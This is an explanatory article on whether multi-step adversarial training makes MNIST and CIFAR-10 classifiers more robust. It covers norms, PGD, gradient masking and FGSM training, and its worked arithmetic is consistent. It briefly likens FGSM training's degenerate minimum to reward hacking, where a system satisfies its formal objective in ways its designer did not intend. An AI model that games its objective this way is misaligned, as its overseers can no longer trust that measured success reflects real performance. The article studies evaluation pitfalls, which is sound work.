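# Does multi-step adversarial training make image classifiers more robust than undefended ones? Evidence from MNIST and CIFAR-10

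## Minimal adversarial distance and how a defence can look better than it is

Multi-step adversarial training trains an image classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image are less likely to produce a wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. During training, an attack program alters each image in many small steps to raise the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. The network then learns from the altered images. An undefended model is a network of the same design trained only on ordinary images. Comparing the robustness of the two is hard because researchers usually measure it by running an attack, and a training method can make the attack less effective without making the network any harder to fool.

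### Images, adversarial examples and the size of a change

Most of the evidence comes from two sets of small images. MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits in greyscale, each 28 × 28 pixels, so a classifier receives 784 numbers and picks one of ten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and lorries. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. Both tasks are close to solved when there is no attacker. After ordinary training, the networks that Mądry and colleagues used reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST and 95.2% on CIFAR-10.

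An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier that was right about the original gets it wrong. The definition assumes the change is too small to alter the correct label. Researchers measure the size of the change with a norm, a rule that turns a change to many pixels into one number. Four norms are in common use, and they can give very different results, as two changes to an MNIST image show (pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white).

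| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel changed by 0.1 | One pixel turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change to any pixel | 0.1 | 1 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | 2.8 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 78.4 | 1 |
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 784 | 1 |

The faint change to the whole image is a tenth the size of the single flipped pixel in L∞, but it is larger in the other three norms, by a factor of 784 in L0. None of the four norms captures what a real attacker might do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that a classifier that fails when attacks are limited by such norms will almost certainly fail under realistic limits too.

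Epsilon (ε) is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make, and its value can be interpreted only if the norm and pixel scale are known. Work on MNIST usually scales pixels from 0 to 1, while work on CIFAR-10 often uses 0 to 255 because image files store each colour channel in eight bits. Mądry and colleagues trained with an L∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST, using the first scale, and 8 on CIFAR-10, using the second. On the 0-to-1 scale, the CIFAR-10 limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, so the MNIST limit is nearly ten times as large. Handwritten digits can tolerate the larger limit because nearly all their pixels are close to pure black or pure white.

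These values are largely conventional. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list 0.1 and 0.3 as the usual L∞ limits for MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and know of no published reasons for them. With an L∞ limit of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one answer, so with ten equally common classes it can be right only about one time in ten. Mądry and colleagues used this to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, measured with a single-step attack. No classifier could be that accurate against every perturbation allowed by that limit, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples.

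### From distances to robust accuracy

The minimal adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, in a stated norm. In symbols, for a classifier f and an input x,

d(x) = the minimum of ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The literature has several names for this quantity. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call it the minimum adversarial distortion, and Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call it the decision boundary distance. It depends on the network, the image and the norm, but not on the attack.

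Robust accuracy, the figure that most papers report, is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack with changes up to ε. If inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack count as having distance 0, robust accuracy at ε is the share of all test inputs whose minimal distance d(x) exceeds ε. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.40. Robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.1 and 20% at ε = 0.3, and it drops through 50% at the median distance, 0.12. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports medians because the median distance is the ε at which accuracy falls to 50%, so nobody has to pick a threshold beforehand. The median also stays usable when an attack fails on some images, whose distances then count as infinite and would make the mean infinite.

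A single robust accuracy figure applies to only one perturbation limit, and the choice of limit can change which defence looks better. Risse and colleagues ran a PGD attack (many small gradient steps, with a return to the allowed region after each) on small CIFAR-10 networks. At an L∞ limit of 1/255, an adversarially trained network kept 62% accuracy, against 57% for a network trained on a different robust loss and 40% for an undefended one. At 4/255 the order of the two defended networks reversed, with 32% for adversarial training, 43% for the other loss and 1% for the undefended network. At 8/255 the figures were 8%, 27% and 0%. Adversarial training beat no defence at all three limits, but the gap varied from 22 percentage points to 31 and then 8. Of 22 papers on robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one limit.

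### What an attack can establish, and what takes a proof

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance. If it fools the classifier with a change of 0.2, the minimal distance is at most 0.2, but a better attack might have managed with 0.05. A failed attack establishes very little. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) explains that failure at ε does not show that the model is safe at ε. Accuracy under attack is therefore also only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Schott and colleagues tightened their bounds by running many different attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each image, but still warned that more effective attacks might exist.

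A certified lower bound is a distance within which somebody has proved that no adversarial example exists, though the true minimal distance may be larger. An exact verifier finds the minimal distance and proves that no smaller change works, but this can take a lot of computation. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given L∞ distance is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), which studies a different family of classifiers, describes the usual alternative of relaxing the problem and accepting a lower bound instead of the exact value.

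*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares lower and upper bounds on the minimal L∞ adversarial distance for ten MNIST images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from PGD. Comparing the upper bounds of a defended and an undefended model cannot prove that training increased the distance, because the attack may have come close to the true distance on the undefended model and stayed far from it on the defended one. A gain on a given image is proved only if the defended model's lower bound exceeds the undefended model's upper bound. With bounds this loose, even a doubling of the true distance could go unproved.

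### A classifier with two pixels

A simple example is a classifier that takes two pixel values, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes the score 3a − b − 0.5. It answers "class A" when the score is above zero and "class B" otherwise. For an image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the score is 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.6, so the answer is class A. To change the answer, an attacker must lower the score by at least 0.6. Lowering a reduces the score by three times the change in a, while raising b reduces it by only the change in b.

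The cheapest way to do this depends on the norm:

- In L∞ only the largest change counts, so the attacker moves both pixels equally. Lowering a by 0.15 and raising b by 0.15 takes off 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6. The minimal distance is 0.15.
- In L2 the attacker moves each pixel in proportion to its effect, with a down by 0.18 and b up by 0.06. The length of that change is √(0.18² + 0.06²), or about 0.19.
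- In L1 every unit of change costs the same, so all of it goes on the more effective pixel. Lowering a by 0.2 is enough, and the distance is 0.2.
- In L0 the distance is one pixel, since changing a alone suffices.

For the first three norms, the distance is the score divided by the size of its slopes, here 3 and −1, measured in a partner norm. Weng and colleagues state this rule in general form. The size is the sum of the slopes' absolute values for L∞ distance (0.6 / 4), their Euclidean length for L2 (0.6 / √10), and the largest absolute value for L1 (0.6 / 3). *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced an attack of the same name, describes the L2 distance as the perpendicular distance from the image to the nearest boundary between classes. In real networks the slopes vary from place to place, and dividing by their largest size in the neighbourhood gives a lower bound on the distance.

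Suppose a weaker attack on the same model changes only b. It has to raise b by 0.6, to 1.0, before the model's answer changes. The result is an adversarial example and a valid upper bound on the minimal distance, but the bound is four times the true distance in L∞ (0.6) and three times the true distance in L1. In L0 it happens to equal the true distance.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks choose their direction from the gradient, the list of slopes of the score, one for each pixel, so they might ignore a pixel that matters if its computed slope is zero. Suppose the designer of the two-pixel classifier adds a step that rounds a up to the next hundredth before computing the score. The rounding step is flat between its jumps, so the computed slope for a is zero, and an attack that follows the gradient moves only b. But all four minimal distances stay the same. Rounding up never lowers the score,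 so it creates no closer adversarial example, and the smallest successful attacks set a to 0.35, 0.32 or 0.30, which rounding leaves unchanged. A researcher who ran the same gradient attack before and after the change would record L∞ distances of 0.15 and 0.6 and report a fourfold gain, although the classifier is no more robust than before.

This is gradient masking, in which gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist nearby. The rounding step is a version of the staircase that Goodfellow (2018) used in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* to show a flaw in CLEVER, a score with which Weng and colleagues estimate the lower bound from the slopes at randomly sampled points. Goodfellow notes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." On a staircase, nearly every sampled slope is zero, so the estimate comes out far too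 high.

Masking has other causes besides flat steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also describe networks with built-in randomness, whose gradients change from one run to the next, and very deep computations, whose gradients shrink to nothing or explode. They found that seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference relied on such effects. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Masking can also be accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found it in networks that read marks on voting papers. Some of these networks were so confident in their answers that the computed gradient was rounded to zero.

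A recent CIFAR-10 defence shows how large the effect can be. "Ensemble everything everywhere" feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested it on 100 images at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Its accuracy was 61.8% against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test, and 54.0% against a PGD attack with 500 steps. They then attacked a simpler version of the model, which combined the layers with a plain average, and used the resulting images against the original defence. This lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. About 50 of the 62 percentage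 points of accuracy measured with AutoAttack were therefore an artefact of using too weak an attack.

Mistakes can also make a defence look weaker than it is. This happened in an earlier version of the same evaluation, where a bug let changes grow to ten times the permitted size. An attack result is an upper bound on robustness only if somebody has checked the size of the change.

### The open question

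According to Zhang and colleagues, every defence that rests on experiment rather than proof ended up broken, except adversarial training. This is only limited evidence in its favour, because many of the broken defences had also withstood every attack their designers tried. As Athalye and colleagues explain, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one success to refute the defence.

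In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) treat it as an open question whether adversarial training with strong attacks such as PGD increases robustness to all attacks or is "effective at preventing only current attacks." "All attacks" covers two separate issues.

One question is whether training on L∞ changes, as Mądry and colleagues did, increased the minimal L∞ distance to an adversarial example or only made PGD worse at finding the examples nearby. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. Even if that is true, an exact verifier or an attack that doesn't use gradients might find closer examples.

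The other is whether the gain extends to other kinds of change, since a real improvement in one norm does not guarantee an improvement in another. If the two-pixel classifier is replaced with one that ignores b and computes 3.5a − 1.15, the image from before still scores 0.6, and the only way to change the answer is to lower a by about 0.17. The L∞ distance therefore rises from 0.15 to 0.17, with no masking involved, while the L2 distance falls from 0.19 to 0.17 and the L1 distance from 0.20 to 0.17. So the classifier is now harder to attack under an L∞ limit but easier to attack under an L2 or L1 limit. By the rules in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, small adversarial examples in L2 would not count as a break of a defence claimed to be robust only in L∞. They would still matter to anyone who wants to know whether the classifier has become harder to fool in general.

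## How multi-step adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until its average loss on a set of labelled images is low. Mądry and colleagues proposed that each image should instead count with the highest loss an attacker could cause by changing it within the allowed limit. With θ for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change and L for the loss, training then has to solve this problem:

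minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes δ. Under an L∞ limit, it contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε. Researchers call this set the ε-ball, although in L∞ it is a cube with sides of length 2ε.

### An attack inside a training problem

The maximum in the brackets is the inner problem. Solving it means attacking the current network by changing the image while the weights stay fixed. The outer problem is the minimisation over θ, which changes the weights while the attacked images stay fixed. Mądry and colleagues trace such min-max problems to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them from the 1930s.

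The formulation is attractive because a low value of ρ would amount to a guarantee. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, then p is above one half and the answer must be right. So if the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, no attack, known or unknown, can produce a wrong answer with an allowed change, and the image's minimal L∞ distance is greater than ε.

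The guarantee requires the true maximum loss, but training uses only the loss that an attack reached, which can be far below the maximum. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on deep learning theory, therefore treats the method as an approximation to the robust objective, one whose quality depends on the strength of the attack, the number of restarts, the shape of the allowed set and the capacity of the model. So a falling training loss can reflect either larger minimal distances or a less effective attack.

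### The training loop

The attack in the loop is PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, give the procedure as pseudocode, and with the random start that Mądry and colleagues used, one update of the weights goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel, so that the attack starts at a random point in the ε-ball.
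3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Move each pixel by a fixed step α, upwards if its slope is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Return any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value (projection), and any pixel outside the valid range, such as 0 to 1, to the end of that range (clipping).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
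6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and the original labels, and update the weights once.

Training uses each altered image only once. When the same original image comes up in the next pass through the data, the attack starts from a new random point and targets the updated network, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running the attack several times per batch.

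Steps 3 and 4 together make up the PGD formula,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where Π stands for the projection. The attack uses only the signs of the slopes because of the L∞ limit. For a small change the loss rises by roughly the sum of each pixel's slope times its change, and since every pixel has its own allowance of ε, the sum is largest when each pixel uses all of it in its own best direction. How steep the slope is makes no difference. Taking the whole ε in a single step gives FGSM, the one-step attack. Many small steps do better on a curved loss surface because the attack can recompute the signs along the way.

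Clipping matters most on MNIST. With a limit of 0.3, a pixel with the value 0.05 could move anywhere from −0.25 to 0.35, but pixel values can't be negative, so clipping keeps it between 0 and 0.35.

The two-pixel classifier from the previous section, which computes 3a − b − 0.5, can illustrate one update. The image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 has a minimal L∞ distance of 0.15. Suppose the attack has ε = 0.2 and takes seven steps of 0.05 from the random start a = 0.60, b = 0.35. Lowering a and raising b both raise the loss, so a reaches its limit of 0.30 after six steps and b reaches its limit of 0.60 after five, and projection keeps them there. The score is then 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the classifier mislabels the image.

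The network now learns from the image (0.30, 0.60) with the label "class A". With the two-class form of cross-entropy and a learning rate of 1, the update changes the score to 3.165a − 0.670b + 0.050. The minimal distance of the original image rises from 0.15 to 0.36. An ordinary update on the unaltered image would have given 3.177a − 0.858b − 0.146 and a distance of 0.27. Some of both gains comes from the larger constant, which training on images of class B would lower again. The slopes' absolute values added up to 4 before the update. Their sum falls to 3.835 with adversarial training and rises to 4.035 with ordinary training. The worst change within the limit lowers the score by ε times this sum, so the adversarial update makes the classifier less sensitive to L∞ changes, while the ordinary update makes it slightly more sensitive.

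### Settings and cost

Mądry and colleagues used these settings for training:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 255 |
| ε | 0.3 | 8 |
| Steps per attack (K) | 40 | 7 |
| Step size (α) | 0.01 | 2 |
| Farthest a pixel can travel (K × α) | 0.4 | 14 |
| Width of the ε-ball (2ε) | 0.6 | 16 |
| Gradient computations per update (K + 1) | 41 | 8 |

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The two CIFAR-10 networks are residual networks, a deep design with shortcuts between layers. One is a standard version, and the other has layers ten times as wide.

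In both cases, the steps can move a pixel farther than ε but not across the full width of the ball. An attack that started at the original image could therefore take every pixel to its limit, but from a random start, a pixel may begin too far from the limit to reach it. If a pixel's starting point is uniformly random and its slope never changes sign, it reaches the limit it is moving toward two times in three with the MNIST settings and seven times in eight with the CIFAR-10 settings. The MNIST figure is an underestimate for pure black pixels, because clipping restricts them to the range from 0 to 0.3, which 40 steps are enough to cross.

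The training attack is thus somewhat weaker than it could be. In later tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, for a total of 2.5ε, so that the attack could reach the edge of the allowed region from any starting point and still move along it. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered the wide network's accuracy by another 4.2 percentage points. An evaluation that only repeats the training attack will overstate robustness, even without gradient masking.

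Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that K-step training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 8 times for the CIFAR-10 settings and 41 times for the MNIST ones. On CIFAR-10, they measured 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes (nearly four days) for seven-step training, which is 6.9 times as long. Wong and colleagues later cut seven-step training to 69 minutes by using lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer passes through the data, though each update still requires the extra gradient computations.

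### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

Step 6 of the loop treats the altered image as a fixed input. This needs a justification, because the worst change to an image depends on the weights and shifts when they do. Mądry and colleagues took theirs from a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one image with the change δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over all allowed δ. If g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously, and if a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

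∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ*), with both gradients taken with respect to θ.

A programmer can find the worst change, δ*, hold it fixed, and compute the gradient as in ordinary training, because the shift in δ* when the weights move has no first-order effect on the loss.

Real networks do not meet the conditions, because their loss is not continuously differentiable. ReLU units have a kink at zero, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, has one wherever two values tie. Mądry and colleagues replied that the kinks form a set of measure zero and that training will never land exactly on one in practice.

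PGD also finds only local maxima. They dealt with this by imagining a smaller allowed set around the point that PGD found, small enough for the local maximum to be the highest point in it. The theorem applies to the smaller set, so the update lowers the loss at that adversarial example. This result is much weaker than the original one, because the loss may go up elsewhere in the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses the same training method and accepts that the theorem "does not strictly apply", but notes that the method works well in experiments against the kind of change used in training.

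The remaining condition is that only one worst change exists. Mądry and colleagues argued in an appendix that this condition is unnecessary, because moving the weights against the gradient at any maximiser will lower φ even if several changes tie for the maximum. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* (Cevher) presents their counterexample, which has one weight and one pixel. Let g = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the maximum is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so all are maximisers. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient there is 1, so the update moves θ below zero and φ goes up. A smaller learning rate does not help, because any move away from zero raises |θ|.

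The mistake in the original proof is to infer that φ must fall when the weights move against the gradient because it rises when they move along it. When maximisers are tied, Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which φ changes in a given direction as the largest of the rates at the tied points, so φ can rise in both directions, as |θ| does at zero.

In the example, zero is the best possible weight, so no update could have improved on it. But the same problem arises whenever two equally bad adversarial examples have gradients that point in broadly opposite directions, because an update that lowers the loss at one raises it at the other. Exact ties are presumably rare in real networks, but a weight update has a finite size, so an adversarial example with nearly the highest loss can overtake the former maximum. Cevher reports that attacks from different starting points end at clearly separate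 changes to the image with similar losses. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) says that assuming a unique worst adversarial example is too strong for most real situations. Theorists still rely on this assumption, for example in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), which notes that the robust objective may not be smooth without it.

Latorre and colleagues tested how much this error matters in practice with a replacement that estimates the steepest direction of descent from the whole set of maximisers rather than from one. On CIFAR-10, it made networks robust faster early in training when they used smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals using averages over the batch. For networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still gave better results, and Latorre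 and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

It is also uncertain whether adversarial training converges. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treated the attacker and the network as two players who take turns making their best response. They proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier. The result does not apply directly to the loop above, which changes the weights only slightly at each step, but it shows that alternating between attack and defence is not guaranteed to converge in general.

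The evidence that training makes progress on the outer problem, minimizing the worst-case loss, is therefore experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that training steadily lowered the loss on PGD examples for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The true maximum loss did not necessarily fall too, since PGD may not find it.

### Attacks from 100,000 starting points

To find out how well PGD solves the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues ran it on five test images from each dataset. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ε-ball and let each run continue until the loss stopped rising. They did this for an undefended network and an adversarially trained one.

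The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They should have varied widely if the loss surface had a few high peaks among many low ones. The adversarially trained network's losses clustered at a much lower value than the undefended network's. In a smaller set of 20 runs per image, which recorded the loss at every step, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off.

The runs did not all end at the same place. The distances between the end points were about what one would expect for two random points in the ball, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. On a straight line between two of them the loss dipped in the middle, though it stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the ball around an image contains a great many separate maxima of about the same height. (This is also why the uniqueness condition in Danskin's theorem is so hard to defend.)

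The experiment is good evidence that the starting point makes little difference to a gradient attack on these images, but it covered only ten of them. Results for the whole MNIST test set look less uniform. In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published a leaderboard of attacks on the MNIST network they released. There, 50 random restarts lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points compared with a single run of PGD, so the attack's success depended on the starting point for roughly one test image in 35.

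### Is PGD a universal first-order attack?

PGD reaches about the same loss from almost any starting point in the ball, and other gradient-based attacks climb the same loss surface. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that none of these attacks will find a much higher loss than PGD does. This would make PGD a "universal" attack among first-order methods, which use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A network that resists PGD should then resist all of them. Because nearly all optimisation in machine learning is first-order, that robustness would cover the attacks in use at the time. Mądry and colleagues compared the idea to cryptography, where a scheme counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

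Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, however, that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist. Random restarts limit how easy such a maximum could be to reach. If one start in 33,000 led to it, 100,000 starts would still miss it about 5% of the time. A maximum reached by one start in a million would probably go unnoticed, but an exact verifier or an attack with well-chosen starting points might find it.

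Tight clustering can also occur with gradient masking. Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight to all 784 pixels of a mid-grey image, after each pixel passes through the rounding step from the previous section. The computed slopes are all zero, so PGD never leaves its random starting point. The random shifts of the 784 pixels largely cancel out, so the scores from different starts have a standard deviation of only about 2% of the largest score change that the limit allows. The best of 100,000 starts achieves about 9% of that change. A histogram of the final losses would show a narrow cluster without outliers, even though every run had missed nearby changes that raise the loss much more. The networks of Mądry and colleagues were not this extreme, since the loss did rise over the first steps, but the restart experiment could easily miss masking that hid only some of the useful slopes.

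The choice of loss is another weak point. PGD maximises cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class, while an attacker needs some other class to have a higher probability. Suppose one allowed change to an image gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, and another gives the correct class 0.45 and the others 0.50 and 0.05. The first has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), so PGD selects it, but only the second makes the network misclassify the image. Cevher argues that maximising cross-entropy can produce weak attacks for this reason, and recommends maximising the lead of a wrong class over the correct one, for each wrong class in turn. This attack is still first-order, so it could beat standard PGD without using more information.

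The conjecture does not cover attacks that don't use gradients. Mądry and colleagues expected these attacks to be weaker because they use less information, which is reasonable when the gradients are informative. When gradients are masked, however, gradient-free attacks can be stronger. The revised version of their paper reports such a case under an L2 limit, where PGD greatly overestimated the robustness of their MNIST network and a gradient-free attack was much more effective.

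Under the L∞ limit used in training, the conjecture has held up fairly well on MNIST. By the time the *mnist challenge* leaderboard closed in 2022, the strongest attack had lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more than PGD with 50 restarts. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had lowered it by 1.4 points more than PGD. These differences are small, but they were measured at only one ε.

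### The role of capacity

Adversarial training needs both a good attack and a network large enough to learn from it. An ordinary classifier has to separate points, one for each training image, while a robust one has to separate the whole cubes around those points. A simple boundary that passes between the points may cut through many of the cubes. Mądry and colleagues expected that separating the cubes would take a larger network, and tested this by training networks of different sizes on the same data.

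"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested networks of increasing size on MNIST. The smallest had two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units, and each later network was double the size of the one before. Even small networks became accurate with ordinary training, but with PGD training at ε = 0.3 they ended up giving the same answer for every image.

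This collapse is a sensible solution to the min-max problem as posed. A network that ignores its input and assigns each digit a probability of one tenth has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, which no attacker can raise. If a small network cannot get its worst-case loss below 2.3, ignoring the input is the best it can do. Such a network also has an infinite minimal distance on the one image in ten it classifies correctly, because no change to the input alters its answer. Minimal distances are therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy on unmodified images.

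The CIFAR-10 networks were large enough to avoid collapse, and the comparison between the standard and the wide version shows a subtler effect:

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD, ε = 8 | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary training | 92.7% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| Standard, PGD training | 79.4% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
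| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The training loss in the last column is measured on the images the network learned from, which for PGD training are attacked images. Extra width lowered this loss from 1.11 to 0.0218, meaning that the probability of the correct class rose from about 33% to about 98% (geometric mean over images). On new images, however, the wide network's accuracy under attack was only 2.1 points higher than the standard network's, and it still misclassified more than half of them. A low training loss therefore does not guarantee robustness on new images, even if PGD solves the inner problem perfectly.

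Width improved accuracy more without an attack than under one. PGD training lowered accuracy without an attack by 13.3 percentage points in the standard network and 7.9 in the wide one. Width did little for undefended networks under attack, so the gain in robustness comes from the training method, not size. Width also did not help with training on one-step FGSM examples, where both sizes had 0.0% accuracy against PGD.

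The results on capacity make any test with an exact verifier harder to interpret, because verifiers need networks small enough to analyse. A short distance to the nearest adversarial example may reflect the network's small size as much as the training method, and a long distance may not carry over to the larger networks that people would want to use.

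## One-step training, where the robustness was an artefact

FGSM training uses the same loop as multi-step adversarial training, except that the attack takes a single step of size ε from the original image, so each update needs only two gradient computations. The method dates from 2014, and models trained with it looked very robust as long as researchers tested them with FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues used one-step adversarial training on their CIFAR-10 networks, with an L∞ limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Under FGSM, the wide network trained this way classified 95.1% of test images correctly, compared with 32.7% for the undefended one. Under PGD, the trained network classified none correctly, so the whole apparent gain of 62 percentage points was an artefact of testing with FGSM.

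The FGSM figures already gave reason to doubt that the network was robust. The FGSM-trained network classified only 90.3% of unmodified images correctly, a lower share than under the FGSM attack, so the attack had made the images easier to classify. An attack that found the highest loss within the limit could not do this, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged.

### How training can make the single step harmless

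In symbols, FGSM training solves this problem:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

The weights θ appear twice, once in the loss and once in the gradient that sets the direction of the step. Training can therefore lower the average loss either by removing the adversarial examples near each image or by changing the gradient so that the step misses them. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (*Ensemble Adversarial Training*, 2017) call the second outcome a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system does well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

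The two-pixel classifier from the earlier sections shows how little has to change. It computes 3a − b − 0.5, and the image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 scores 0.6. With ε = 0.2, FGSM reaches the same misclassified image as PGD did, a = 0.3 and b = 0.6. Now add a fine ripple to the score:

3a − b − 0.5 − 0.04 sin(100(a − 0.5)) + 0.02 sin(100(b − 0.4))

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.06, but it is steep. At the image, it changes the slope for a from 3 to −1 and the slope for b from −1 to 1. FGSM uses only the signs of the slopes, so it now moves both pixels the wrong way, to a = 0.7 and b = 0.2. The score rises to about 1.35, which makes the attacked image easier to classify than the original. The minimal L∞ distance was 0.15 before the ripple and must still be between 0.135 and 0.165, so the classifier is about as easy to fool as before.

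In a real network, the process could go as follows:

1. At first the slopes at an image are a good guide to the whole ε-ball. FGSM finds changes that are nearly the worst possible, and learning from them makes the network more robust.
2. Some updates bend the loss surface close to the images, so that the slopes there no longer match the slopes further out.
3. The single step then lands where the loss is low. Training counts this as success and does nothing to undo the bend.
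4. Adversarial examples elsewhere in the ball never enter the training data, so the robustness gained earlier can disappear.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that accuracy rose under attack on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their FGSM-trained network correctly classified 76.6% of unmodified images, 86.2% of FGSM images at ε = 2 and 88.7% at ε = 8. They called this effect label leaking. A label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it.

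They argue that this happens because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels depends on that label. A single step produces a simple, predictable pattern, which a network can learn to recognise. One result supports this explanation: the effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a one-step attack that ignores the true label and instead targets the class the network considers least likely. Accuracy was then 77.3% without an attack and 72.0% to 73.4% with one. Leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, whose patterns are more varied. On an older FGSM-trained MNIST network, they counted 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to raise accuracy under attack above normal accuracy.

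This cannot be the full explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even when the attack does not receive the true label, and attributes it to steps that lower the loss instead of raising it, as in the two-pixel example. Tramèr and colleagues found that attack images computed on a one-step-trained network were easier for other networks too. An undefended ImageNet network misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of the images computed on an undefended network of the same design. The network classifying them could not have learned a hidden code, so the images themselves must have been less harmful.

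### Better attacks on the same networks

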